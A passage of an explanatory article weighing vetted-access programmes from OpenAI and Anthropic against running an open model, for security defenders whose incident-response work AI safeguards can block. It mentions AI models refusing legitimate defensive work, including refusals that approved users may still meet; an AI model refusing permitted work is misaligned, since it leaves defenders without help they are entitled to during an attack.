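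### Could vetted access meet this need?

Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, thinks American companies should change who gets access instead of removing their safeguards. OpenAI takes this approach. By 21 July it had added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, and it encouraged other defenders to apply.

Anthropic now offers something close to what Hugging Face needed. Under the rules it updated on 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has a level called Defense Access, which covers responding to incidents and analysing malicious software. Companies and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Higher levels for professional attack testing take longer and are open only to organisations.

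Two days is fast for an identity check, but during a break-in hackers may need only a few hours to take what they want. Vetted access therefore works best for defenders who apply before they need it. A security firm that works for clients needs a separate approval, which takes about another week. The extra wait affects the many small companies that hire such firms in an emergency. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still see some refusals.

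Vetted access also offers less privacy than running an open model. Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, whereas Hugging Face could analyse stolen passwords without sending them to anyone. Companies in China, which the hacker in Zhuhai and the Changsha group both attacked, can't get the American models at all.

Vetted access would probably have solved most of the problem in July for a large company in a supported country. Other defenders still have good reason to keep an open model ready. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, recommends one as a backup, but not as a replacement for providers' safeguards. She said that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. That claim was too strong even in July, given OpenAI's programme,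 and Anthropic's new rules have since weakened it further.

Before an attack, somebody has to buy or rent hardware for the backup, check the model and practise using it. A small company may have to use a hosted copy, which means sending the attack data to another firm after all.
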